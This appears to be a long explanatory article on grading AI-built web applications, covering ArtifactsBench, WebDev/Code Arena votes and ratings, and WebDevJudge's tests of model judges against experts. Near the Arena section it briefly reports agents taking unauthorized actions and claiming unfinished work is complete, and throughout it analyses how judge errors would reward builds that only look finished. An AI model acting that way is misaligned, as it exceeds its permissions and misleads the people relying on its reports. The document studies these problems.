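The page's score is the average of its block scores. The block scores make it easier to see what went wrong than a single percentage of matching pixels, but the scale is very strict about position. Applied literally, it would give 0.5 to every block of the parking page that sits 10 pixels too low, the same 50% as in the pixel comparison. A model can hardly measure two pixels by eye, so in practice the judge may be more lenient than its instructions.

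The score also depends on how the judge divides the page into blocks, and it makes this division anew each time. Suppose it gives a navigation bar 1, a calendar 0.75, a list of spaces 0.5 and a missing footer 0, for an average of 56%. If it instead splits the missing footer into three blocks, for the address, the links and the opening hours, the average for the same page falls to 38%.

### How far the two graders agree with people

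He's team had people recheck 250 of the browser agent's functional checks, drawn from about 100 workflows. The agent, which ran on GLM-4.6V, had judged 218 of them (87.2%) correctly. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 91%. As with Vibe Code Bench, the published figures leave out the share of working features and the split between false passes and false fails, so nobody can calculate kappa from them.

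The team tested the visual judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, differently. For 100 target images, they compared its ranking of the builds with a human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four builds differ only by a swap of two neighbors, the correlation is 0.8.

The judge's correlation with people averaged 0.66, compared with 0.78 between people. The median was 0.80, so on half of the images the judge did about as well as a person. The other half must have averaged 0.52 or less to bring the average down to 0.66, so on some pages the judge's ranking was only weakly related to the human one.

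The team also checked whether using a different judge would change the results. Four vision-language models graded 567 pages from 153 projects, and all four ranked the four coding models in the same order, although some gave higher scores than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a judge and one of the coding models, and all four judges, including Gemini itself, ranked it last.

For the functional checks, the team replaced GLM-4.6V with GPT-5 mini. The average score of three coding models moved only from 31.4 to 31.7, because a 2.0-point loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 offset most of a 2.1-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper discloses that some of its authors have worked at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-4.6V. None of the eight models in the main comparison was from Zhipu.

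### ArtifactsBench and its checklists

ArtifactsBench, from Tencent's Hunyuan team, has no target images, so it grades each of its 1,825 requests against a separate checklist. The requests cover games, web applications, simulations, drawings made with code, management systems and other small programs that a model can write in one answer. A language model drafted each checklist, and people revised it. Experts curated 10% of the checklists by hand, and on these the annotators agreed with a kappa of at least 0.8.

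Every checklist has ten items worth up to 10 points each. Five concern what people see and five concern the code. The instructions for writing the checklists contain an example for an online chess game:

| Item | How the judge scores it |
|---|---|
| Chess rules | 0 points if pieces can't move properly, 5 for basic moves, 10 for all the rules, including castling |
| Playing over a network | 5 points off if the program doesn't resend lost messages |
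| Extra features | 3 points for each useful surprise, such as live comments on the moves, up to 10 |
| Unnecessary features | 3 points off for each one, such as a built-in music player |
| Appearance | Points off for crowded elements, glaring colors and a chaotic layout |
| Smoothness | 5 points off for each action without visible feedback |

The remaining items cover the server, saving and resuming games, error handling, and code organization. The first four items change with the request, while the other six stay much the same.

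Some of these items grade things that nobody asked for. A chess game that does exactly what the request says can't score more than 90, because it gets nothing for extra features. Liu and colleagues forbade such items in their own checklists. If the score were used as a reward, it would teach a model to add unrequested features, up to the point where the judge considers one unnecessary.

### From three screenshots to one score

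ArtifactsBench opens each build in a browser window of 1024 × 768 pixels and takes three screenshots, before, during and after a scripted interaction. The paper doesn't explain how one script can operate 1,825 different programs, and elsewhere it describes the screenshots as taken at fixed intervals. The difference affects the grade because screenshots taken on a timer show whether an animation moves, but they show the effect of a button only if something has clicked it.

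The judge then receives the request, the coding model's full answer, the checklist and the screenshots, and returns its scores. The main judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second is the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Both score all ten items in one call, although Peng and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on long coding records when checking several items at once.

To compare the judge with people, the team took six models' builds for 280 requests. Several experienced frontend engineers scored every build without seeing the judge's scores, and the median of their scores counted as the correct one. The six builds for each request form 15 pairs, or 4,200 pairs in total, and the team counted how often the judge and the engineers agreed on which build in a pair was better.

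| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| Screenshots without the code | 74.9% |
| Code without screenshots | 79.1% |
| Code and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Code and several screenshots | 90.95% |

The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the screenshots did. With the code and several screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 71.3%, up from 68.1% with one screenshot. ArtifactsBench gives two different figures for Qwen with the code alone, 72.4% and 61.8%, so it is unclear how much the screenshots helped Qwen overall. WebDevJudge, which compares model judges with human experts, runs a similar experiment on other builds.

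The 90.95% agreement is high, but the six models may have made the task easy. If they ranged from weak to strong, most pairs had an obvious winner, and a judge that saw only the models' names and always picked the stronger one would also have agreed with the engineers most of the time.

### Comparing rankings of models

ArtifactsBench also reports a match with WebDev Arena, where visitors vote between two builds. The team ranked the same models by ArtifactsBench score and by votes, and measured the distance between the two lists with Spearman's footrule:

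consistency = 1 − (sum of the places by which the models differ) / (largest possible sum)

The result was 94.4%, compared with 69.4% for WebBench, an older benchmark that runs fixed tests. Both percentages would fit a list of 12 models, for which the largest possible sum of rank differences is 72. If there were 12, a consistency of 94.4% means the rankings differ by four places in total, for example because two pairs of neighbors are swapped.

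The consistency score makes poor matches look better than they are, because two random orderings of 12 models score about 34% on average. WebBench's 69.4% is therefore only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

OpenAI's o3-mini ranks somewhat higher in ArtifactsBench than among the voters. Zhang's team plausibly attributes this to the quality of the model's code, which voters don't see.

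### Why a matching ranking is weaker evidence

A ranking of models rests on averages, and averaging removes most of a judge's mistakes. Suppose model X writes the better build for 70% of 1,825 requests, and model Y for the other 30%. A poor judge picks the better of two builds only 60% of the time. It prefers X in

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of the comparisons. That makes about 986 wins for X and 839 for Y, and the chance that bad luck reverses the order is less than one in a thousand. So the judge almost certainly ranks the two models correctly, although it is wrong about four out of every ten pairs of builds. For a leaderboard this may be good enough, but as a reward in training, the same judge would often push the model toward the worse build.

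A judge can also rank models correctly for the wrong reason. Strong models tend to write longer answers and better-looking pages, so a judge that just rewarded length or polish would put many models in the right order. In Liu and colleagues' scores, looks and usability also correlated strongly across models but only weakly across individual builds.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FigmaEval*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same designs. Eleven models designed the screens for 84 products in the design program Figma, producing editable design files rather than running applications. Three vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded every design on 22 criteria. Professional designers chose the better of two designs without knowing who had made them.

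Eleven models form 55 pairs. According to the published scores, the judges and the designers ranked 48 of these pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order, and the designers had one tie. They therefore agreed on 89% of the untied pairs of models. On individual pairs of designs, the same judges agreed with the designers 76.6% of the time.

All six reversed pairs involve five models in the middle of the list, which won between 46.8% and 49.5% of their comparisons with the designers. The judges correctly ranked the four best models and the two worst, where the gaps were wide. Almost any sensible judge will therefore show good ranking agreement on a list with many wide gaps.

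Judges disagree on the order of the best models, which readers care about most. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.8 in ArtifactsBench, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet (55.8), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.2) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (51.6). With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, the same Gemini model ranked below all three. ArtifactsBench describes the two rankings as highly consistent, with small differences at the top.

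Gemini may favor its own style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to prefer their own image captions, and that using a panel of judges reduces the effect. But Qwen was the weaker judge by the engineers' standard, so its ranking may be the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also doesn't always rank its own builds first, and later gave them 57.7 points to GPT-5's 72.6.

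### Vision-language models as design critics in 2026

The judges in FigmaEval agreed with the designers more often when they scored more criteria. They agreed on 65.6% of pairs when they gave one overall score, 71.2% when they scored six broad areas, such as layout and consistency, and 76.6% when they scored all 22 criteria. *WebVR* (2026), which has models recreate web pages from videos, found that judges without a rubric gave inflated scores that were so close together that good and bad models were hard to tell apart.

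Models seem to judge design poorly without guidance. In *PerceptUI* (2026), vision-language models with no special training for the task performed close to chance at picking the better designed of two screenshots. Its pairs may be harder than those in FigmaEval, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional designers rated 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including color, typography and layout, and 12 models rated the same pages. The seven frontier models' rankings of the pages correlated with the designers' at only 0.50 to 0.57, and their scores differed from the designers' by about one point on average.

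The team then damaged 660 pages in controlled ways, for example by breaking the spacing or typography, and showed the models each page before and after. The models had to pick the damaged version, name the design principle it violated and mark where the damage was. Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the damaged version about 91% of the time but getting all three answers right in only 24.7% of cases.

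Two of the models also scored the damaged pages one at a time. Qwen3.8-Max gave the same overall score before and after the damage in 86.4% of cases, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 83.5%. Yet when Qwen3.8-Max was shown both versions, it picked out the damaged one about 80% of the time. If its single-page scores were used as a reward, a coding model would usually get no extra reward for fixing a page's spacing. Its choices between two versions would give a much clearer signal.

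Pairwise comparison is limited too, because it doesn't measure how good the winner is. Deng and colleagues also had the models design pages from written requirements. Kimi K3's pages won 79.5% of their comparisons, according to a model judge, but averaged only 3.18 out of 5 for quality on a scale the team had adjusted to the designers' ratings.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Even a judge with perfect taste can only grade what is in the picture. Suppose Ana reserves space 14 in the parking application, and a screenshot taken right afterwards shows the reservation in her list. Several questions remain open:

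| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the application keep the times Ana typed, or does it always show 9:00 to 12:00? | A second reservation with other times |
| Is the reservation still there tomorrow? | The page after a reload or a restart of the server |
| Does Ben see that the space is taken? | The page in another browser, with Ben signed in |
| Can someone reserve a space without signing in, by sending a request directly to the server? | The server's reply to such a request |

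ArtifactsBench's three pictures cover one short interaction and don't settle any of these questions. Zhang's team acknowledges that the pictures may not show faults in longer sequences of actions, and suggests recording video or checking the page's internal state. The benchmark's judge also reads the code and may detect that nothing saves the reservation. But reading code can lead to false passes, as it did for the judges that read code in WebDevJudge.

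Vision2Web's browser agent tests more, since it types, submits and looks at the result. The checks that depend on stored data were among the hardest for the coding models. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66.3% of the checks on navigation, but only 43.6% of those on creating, changing and deleting records and 33.3% of those on files and media. Vision2Web found that stronger models often delivered sites that looked largely complete but didn't save everything to the database, or whose pages showed different data from what was on the server.

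The visual half of the grade can't detect this, and the instructions make it easier to miss by telling the coding agent to fill its database with sample data that matches the target images. A forum that reads its posts from the database then looks identical in screenshots to one with the same posts typed into the page. To tell them apart, the testing agent has to add a post and look for it later. The published forum workflow stops as soon as the new post appears on the screen, without reloading the page or opening it in a second browser, so, as with Zeeter, a site that keeps posts only in the browser would pass every step.

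## WebDev Arena, where visitors vote between two builds

On WebDev Arena, the person who writes the request also grades the result, whereas ArtifactsBench's judge has to infer what the requester wanted. LMArena (now called Arena), the group behind Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbot answers, opened the site in December 2024. Visitors have cast several hundred thousand votes on web builds.

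### From a request to a vote

LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes the original site, where a visitor types a request such as "Build a simple chess game" and two anonymous models each build it. The programs run side by side, and the visitor can try both before voting for one, a tie or "both bad". According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, visitors also see programs with errors, so a build that crashes can still be voted on.

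The site promised the models a $1 million tip for good work and told them to put everything into one file, using the React toolkit. Given the parking request, a model could draw a map of the spaces but could, at best, store the reservations in the visitor's browser. Visitors chose "both bad" in 18% of votes, often because a model had used a library that doesn't exist or had written code that wouldn't compile.

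In November 2025 LMArena replaced the system behind WebDev Arena with Code Arena. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, models now work as agents that create and edit files in several steps while the visitor watches the application take shape. In July 2026 Arena added databases, sign-in and connections to outside services. According to Arena (2026), the voting buttons appear only after the visitor has opened both previews, and the visitor can also look at the code and the database. Visitors don't have to click anything inside the applications before voting.

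LMArena wants voters to consider whether an application does what it should, is clear and responsive, and matches the request, along with design and taste. The leaderboard gives each model a single score, so readers can't tell whether a model won because its applications worked or because they looked better.

### From votes to ratings

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives every player a rating and turns the gap between two ratings into a probability of winning. LMArena compares its ratings to the Elo ratings in chess. On the usual chess scale, the formula is

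P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A program then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If X and Y were the only models and X won 65 of their 100 votes, X's rating would be about 108 points higher, because 400 × log₁₀(65/35) is about 108. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted win rates.

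The method also ranks models that were never compared directly. If Y also beats Z 65% of the time, Z is rated another 108 points lower, and the formula predicts that X would beat Z in 78% of votes. This assumes that one number can describe a model on every kind of request. In LMArena's early data, Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the worst models at building games but did much better in other categories, so its overall rating was a poor guide for someone who wanted a game.

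A rating also doesn't show whether a model's applications work. LMArena counts "both bad" votes as ties, so two broken builds have the same effect on the ratings as two excellent ones that the visitor couldn't choose between. Ties made up 26% of all votes in the original data, and about two thirds of them were "both bad".

### The ranking in 2026

The ranking is now called Code Arena: WebDev. According to Arena (2026), it had 391,241 votes on 90 models on June 19, 2026, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1654 points. By early September, Arena listed 127 models. An OpenAI model led with 1796 points, followed by two Anthropic models with 1764 and 1688, and a Mistral model came last with 1081. The top two were probably GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had joined a few days before.

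| The leader (1796) against | Gap | Predicted share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Second place (1764) | 32 | 55% |
| Third place (1688) | 108 | 65% |
| Last place (1081) | 715 | 98% |

The lead means that about 55 of 100 visitors would pick the leader's build over the runner-up's. It is uncertain, because Arena gives margins of error of 19 points for the leader and 15 for the runner-up, and their ranges overlap. More than a dozen models joined between then and late October, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the order at the top may have changed.

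These ratings are separate from the old WebDev Arena ranking, because LMArena started again from zero in November 2025, arguing that votes from different environments shouldn't be mixed. They are also separate from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points in November. That index is based on signals such as task completion and user complaints in about a million agent sessions.

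### The 10,501 requests

LMArena has released 10,501 requests from the original site, each with the code that two models wrote for it and the visitor's vote. The topics include website design, games, app design, simulations, copies of well-known sites, digital tools and jokes. LMArena also sorted its vote data into 11 categories. The largest were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and copies of existing sites (11.6%). A typical request for a copy is "Create a Hacker News clone". Nearly all of these are things that a person can compare after looking at or playing with them for a minute.

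Many visitors clicked on a sample prompt on the front page instead of writing their own request. LMArena removed the duplicates, which cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473. The ranking hardly changed, apart from a few swaps such as one between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, but the full set of votes covers far fewer different applications than its size suggests.

The data needs a lot of cleaning before anyone can use it to test a grader. Li and colleagues, who built WebDevJudge from it, removed very short requests and exact duplicates, then had a model remove requests that were harmful, unclear or impossible to build as a web page. They ran both programs for each remaining request and dropped every pair in which either program failed to start or showed a blank page. This left 1,713 of the 10,501 entries.

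### One hundred votes, judged again

Li and colleagues suspected that the votes reflected personal bias more than quality. For 100 pairs, they had two experts use the running applications and choose the better one without a rubric, then compared the results with the original votes. The kappa values in the table are estimates. They assume that everyone called a tie in 26% of cases, as visitors to the site did, and otherwise chose left and right equally often.

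| Who is compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Estimated kappa, ties included | Estimated kappa, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| The two experts | 65.0% | 91.3% | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. Voters and experts gave the same verdict on 53 pairs and disagreed on 47. If "ties left out" means dropping every pair that either side called a tie, the 77.4% agreement rate implies that at most 68 pairs remained, because 77.4% of 68 is about 53. Voters and experts therefore chose opposite winners in at most 15 pairs. In the other 32 or more disagreements, one side picked a winner and the other called a tie. By the same calculation, the two experts chose opposite winners in at most 6 of their 35 disagreements. People mostly agree on which build is better, but they often disagree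 on whether the difference is large enough to matter.

The sample is also only 100 pairs, so the true figure behind the 53% could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. If those pairs came from the cleaned set, they were harder to judge than the average pair that visitors voted on, because cleaning had removed the pairs in which one program didn't start, and almost everybody would agree on those.

### Why voters and experts disagree

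Enough careless voting would explain the drop in agreement from 91.3% to 77.4%. If some visitors click left or right at random, and the rest agree with an expert as often as the experts agree with each other, about 34% of the votes would have to be random. That is a lot, but visitors get a free application whether or not they vote carefully. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began removing users with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025 because their votes seemed arbitrary.

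Random votes do limited damage to a ranking, as do random errors by a model judge. If a model wins 65% of careful votes against another, and 34% of all votes are random, its share drops to 60% and the measured gap between the two shrinks from 108 points to 70.

Taste is another explanation, and here the experts aren't necessarily right. Someone who asks for a parking application may prefer a big colorful map, while a software engineer prefers a compact table. The visitor also knows what the application is for. If it's for a company where people park all day, a build that reserves whole days suits them better than one with hourly slots, even if an expert would give the whole-day build a lower grade.

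The two groups may also have tested different things. An expert whose job is to compare two applications will probably try the buttons, while a visitor who has just watched two pages appear may vote based on the first screen. If so, the votes and the expert labels measure different qualities, and more votes would not bring them closer together.

The data can't separate these explanations, because each pair has only one original vote. Showing visitors the same pair again a week later would help, because careless voters would often change their votes, while people with a settled taste would mostly repeat theirs. To test the third explanation, the site would have to record what visitors click before they vote.

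### What a quick vote rewards

Votes have an advantage over every checklist described so far because nobody has to define a good application in advance. Zeeter's testers had to decide whether a missing confirmation message was a fault, whereas a visitor can notice that the application feels unresponsive and pick the other one. Votes also reflect obvious failures, such as a blank page or a game that doesn't start, and whether a game is fun, which no test script can check.

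Visitors are much worse at detecting what happens after the first minute. For example, two models might build the parking application. One build has an attractive map but loses every reservation when the user reloads the page, while the other looks plain but saves everything. If 20 of 100 visitors reload the page and choose the plain build, and 70% of the other 80 prefer the attractive one, the broken build wins by 56 votes to 44. That corresponds to a lead of 42 points, which is more than the gap between the two best models in September.

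Before July 2026, visitors to WebDev Arena couldn't compare two builds properly because the builds had no database. Now they can, but a visitor trying an application for fun is unlikely to come back the next day, sign in as a second member or send requests directly to the server.

The evidence on how much looks influence votes is indirect. The company has studied style in text answers, and in August 2025 it found that style had different effects in search answers than in ordinary chat, so it switched the search ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry method while it investigated. For web builds, the clearest hint is the weak link between looks and usability in WebCraftBench's individual builds. If the link is also weak on Arena, people who vote on looks will often choose the less usable of two applications.

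### Criticism and what the operator has done about it

In a note titled *WebDev Arena*, Simon Willison objected to the name, arguing that the site was really a benchmark for React, TypeScript and Tailwind, the three tools its instructions prescribed. LMArena listed the same restriction among the site's limitations, along with the limit of a single file, which is unlike real software projects. It has since addressed much of this. In February 2026 it split the ranking between simple HTML pages and React applications with several files, and in July it added a separate ranking for full-stack applications.

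The site's rules can affect a model's rating as much as the model's quality does. The original site made models return their code in a fixed data format. When LMArena let the same models answer freely, their ratings rose by 13 to 89 points. With an 89-point gap, the unrestricted version of a model would win 62% of votes against the restricted version. Arena now sometimes lists the same model twice, once with its maker's own agent program, which at least lets readers see the effect of the setup.

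Companies can also have models tested anonymously before release, so luck can affect which version they publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 19 points, and releases the one with the highest rating. On average, that rating will be about 15 points too high. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until they receive enough new votes after release. The new votes reduce the error because they are no more likely to overrate the chosen version than to underrate it.

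Some biases come from how the site presents the two builds. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into votes between two models. It found that these voters favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena corrected the rankings for text, images, search and documents, but did not mention the ranking for web builds in its announcement.

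LMArena, which runs the site, largely agrees with the more basic complaint that votes are just opinions. It calls human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concludes that everyone should be able to contribute. That is a fair answer for a ranking of what people like, but it doesn't address the finding of Li's team, because more voters can't correct for something that most of them never check. When it introduced Code Arena, the company promised to audit its votes for bias before each change to the site and to report how often different raters agree. The September ranking shows the number of votes and a margin for each model, but no agreement figure. The margins cover only chance variation in which votes came in. The program that calculates the rankings, *Arena-Rank*, is public, so outsiders can at least check the arithmetic.

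The company has also started to measure behavior that voters miss. In October 2026 it introduced an index of how often agents take unauthorized actions, credit the wrong source or claim that unfinished work is complete. The last of these is close to the problem of faked features.

But Arena also uses the votes to train automatic graders. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) announced AutoEvals in July, a method that ranks models with reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. They learn from millions of votes across the whole site, not just those on web builds. A reward model that learned from the 56 to 44 vote on the parking application would give the higher reward to the build that loses the reservations.

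## WebDevJudge, which compares model judges with human experts

Testing whether a model judge can replace Arena's visitors requires builds that people have already judged. WebDevJudge, which Li and colleagues made from the Arena data in October 2025, has 654 pairs of such builds. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the work for a talk in 2026. Experts tried both applications in each pair and preferred the first in 269 cases, preferred the second in 276 and called a tie in 109. The benchmark tests whether a model judge reaches the same verdicts.

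The set leans toward interactive applications because the team dropped requests that implied fewer than two interactions, along with harmful and unclear ones. These filters cut 6,730 requests to 2,460. "Build a game of chess" implied enough interaction to qualify, while "site for selling craft chocolate bars" did not.

### How the experts reached their labels

Two of the researchers labeled the pairs. They had to use the applications before judging them, and to prioritize function over appearance unless the request was about design. They had to pick a winner whenever they saw an important difference. In difficult cases they followed a rubric tree for the request, which has three branches that end in yes-or-no checks. The examples here are for the parking application.

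| Branch | Example of a leaf | Average number of leaves | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The page is for reserving parking spaces | 3.6 | 1 |
| Static quality | Each space shows its number | 15.6 | 3 |
| Dynamic behavior | A member can cancel a reservation | 10.6 | 2 |

Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one for each request. When a request named a well-known product, the model's tree was sometimes more detailed than a human-written one. For general requests, some of its leaves were too specific or too broad.

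### What agreement between annotators proves

The team tested the method on small samples before labeling the rest.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators without a rubric (100 pairs) | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Two annotators with a human-written rubric (50 pairs) | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| A third annotator with Gemini's rubric, against the labels from the human-written one | 90.0% | 95.1% |

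Most of the improvement is in agreement about ties, since the annotators had rarely picked opposite winners even without a rubric. With only 50 pairs in the sample, the true figure behind the 92.0% could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

A shared rubric makes annotators agree with each other, whatever criteria it contains. For example, if Gemini's tree for the parking application includes a monthly calendar, both annotators will mark down a build that has only a map, even if the person who made the request wanted a map.

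Li and colleagues don't report how often the rubric-guided labels matched the users' original votes, so it is unclear whether the rubric brought the experts closer to users. They report only that labels made without a rubric matched the votes in 53.0% of pairs. The third annotator's result shows that the labels depend little on the wording of one rubric tree, but this annotator probably shared the others' training and habits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the views of one professional group.

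The labels are best understood as the choices of an engineer who checks functions first. They may be a better standard than the votes for catching broken applications, since few visitors test an application for more than a minute.

### The best judge agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs

WebDevJudge tested 17 models as judges. In pairwise comparison, a judge received the request and the code of both builds, plus an initial screenshot of each if the judge could read images. It scored both builds from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, such as core functionality, error handling and visual consistency. The build with the higher total won if the gap was more than one point, and otherwise the result was a tie. In single grading, the judge scored each build in a separate call.

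| Judge | Single grading | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Human experts | – | 84.6% |

A judge that handed out wins and ties as often as the experts did would agree with them 37.5% of the time by chance. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa is about 0.53 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for the humans. The paper doesn't identify who gave the human verdicts behind the 84.6% agreement rate. If those verdicts came from the annotators who wrote the labels, the comparison favors the humans.

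Pairs that the experts rated as ties account for more than half of GPT-4.1's errors. The model agreed with the experts on 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner (83.5%) but on only 5 of the 109 ties, for a total of 460 out of 654 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 11 of the ties. A judge that never calls a tie can't score above 83.3% on this benchmark.

Missed ties mostly add noise to a ranking of models, but they can do more harm in training. If two parking applications are equally good and the judge still prefers one, training reinforces whatever caused the preference, such as a darker color scheme or longer code.

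### Grading builds together and apart

Pairwise comparison beat single grading by more than 8 points on average, and by more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To score a build on its own, a judge needs a fixed idea of what deserves a 3 or a 4, but to compare two builds it only needs to notice differences. Agreement between judges supports this explanation. Two models usually gave the same verdict on more than 75% of pairs when they compared the builds directly, but on 50% to 65% when they graded them separately.

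Yes-or-no checks reduce the problem. The team replaced the five-point scales with the rubric trees, so a judge grading one build only had to mark each leaf as met or not. When comparing two builds, the judge decided which was better on each leaf. The table leaves out the pairs the experts called ties.

| Judge | Single, five-point scales | Single, rubric tree | Pairwise, five-point scales | Pairwise, rubric tree |
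|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.4% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.4% |

Across the eight models tested both ways, the rubric trees added about 10 points to single grading and almost nothing to pairwise comparison. Part of the gain may be an artifact, because the experts had used the same trees to write the labels, so the trees gave the judges the experts' own criteria. An independent rubric might help less.

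Criteria made little difference in pairwise comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on 70.0% of pairs when asked only which build was better, and on 70.2% when given the 13 criteria. In FigmaEval, by contrast, judges of design screens improved by 11 points as the number of criteria grew. Picking the more polished screen may depend more on knowing what to look for than picking the better build does.

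Training needs a numeric reward for each attempt, and getting these rewards from pairwise comparison can take many judge calls. Four attempts at a request form six pairs, which take six calls, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Grading each attempt on its own takes four calls.

### Judges rely on the code

To see which evidence the judges used, the team withheld either the code or the screenshots.

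| Judge (pairwise comparison) | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

The judges lost between 3.7 and 10.7 points without the code, but at most 2.6 points without the screenshots. In single grading, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better when they saw only the code.

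In ArtifactsBench, by contrast, adding several screenshots to the code raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with engineers by about 12 points. Those screenshots followed an interaction, while Li and colleagues supplied only the first screen, which may add little information beyond the code.

### Position, wording and accumulated errors

**Position bias.** The team told the judges to ignore the order of the builds, then swapped the order and asked again. When GPT-4.1 only named a winner, its verdict changed with the order in 16.7% of pairs, almost always in favor of whichever build came second. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the first build when it named a winner and slightly preferred the second when it scored criteria. Average agreement doesn't reveal these biases. It differed by at most 1.5 points between the two orders because the better build came first about half the time. If a training program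 always showed GPT-4.1 an old build first and the new attempt second, GPT-4.1 would systematically overrate new attempts.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if its verdicts differ. When GPT-4.1 scored criteria, this lowered its agreement with the experts from 70.3% to 68.3%. Among the pairs whose verdicts flipped, real ties were no more common than wins for either build, so most of the new ties were wrong.

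**Equivalent features.** One rubric required a row for grading a "Demonstration", with a label and stars. The page had a row called "Presentation" that served the same purpose. The human annotators accepted it. The code-reading judge and the agent that used the page rejected it, although they had been told to accept equivalent features with different wording. Used as rewards, such verdicts would favor builds that happen to use the rubric's words.

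**Errors accumulate across the agent's stages.** WebDevJudge also presents an agent with three stages: a planner lists what to check, an executor operates the page, and a summarizer combines the results. The rubric tree served as the plan, and the executor was UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model trained to operate graphical interfaces. The agent agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs in single grading, while GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% with the same trees by only reading the code.

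A mistake in one stage carries over into the next. In one case, a request needed categories of some kind, but Gemini's tree specified one called "Organization". GPT-4.1 and the human experts accepted the page's own categories as equivalent. UI-TARS, the executor, applied the overly narrow plan literally, so the summarizer counted a working feature as missing. The executor also had few chances to recover from a wrong click, since the team limited it to five steps for a simple check and 15 for a complex one.

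### 502 checks with known answers

To separate these causes, the team wrote a test that checks one function at a time. For each of 105 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed up to five tasks with expected results, and annotators tried every task on a generated page. Of the 502 tasks, 279 worked and 223 did not. The most common faults were elements that did nothing (35.9%) and missing elements (30.9%). The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

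| Grader | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Broken functions it passes | Working functions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 43% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 51% | 7% |

UI-TARS and GPT-4.1 have the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 treats code that looks relevant as working code. UI-TARS attributes its own failures to the build, for example when it overlooked a "regenerate" button visible in the screenshot.

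These errors can reverse the order of two builds. Suppose one parking application shows every element in the rubric tree but none of its functions work, while another works completely but lacks half of the visible elements. Both get full marks for intention. With the weights 1, 3 and 2, and assuming that each grader makes its average errors on the dynamic leaves and none on the others, the scores are:

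| Build | Correct score | Score with GPT-4.1's errors | Score with UI-TARS's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks complete, nothing works | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Everything works, half the elements missing | 75% | 72% | 65% |

Both graders give the higher score to the build that doesn't work. GPT-4.1 gives credit for many functions that are broken, and UI-TARS fails many that work. This can easily happen because half of the score's weight is on what is visible.

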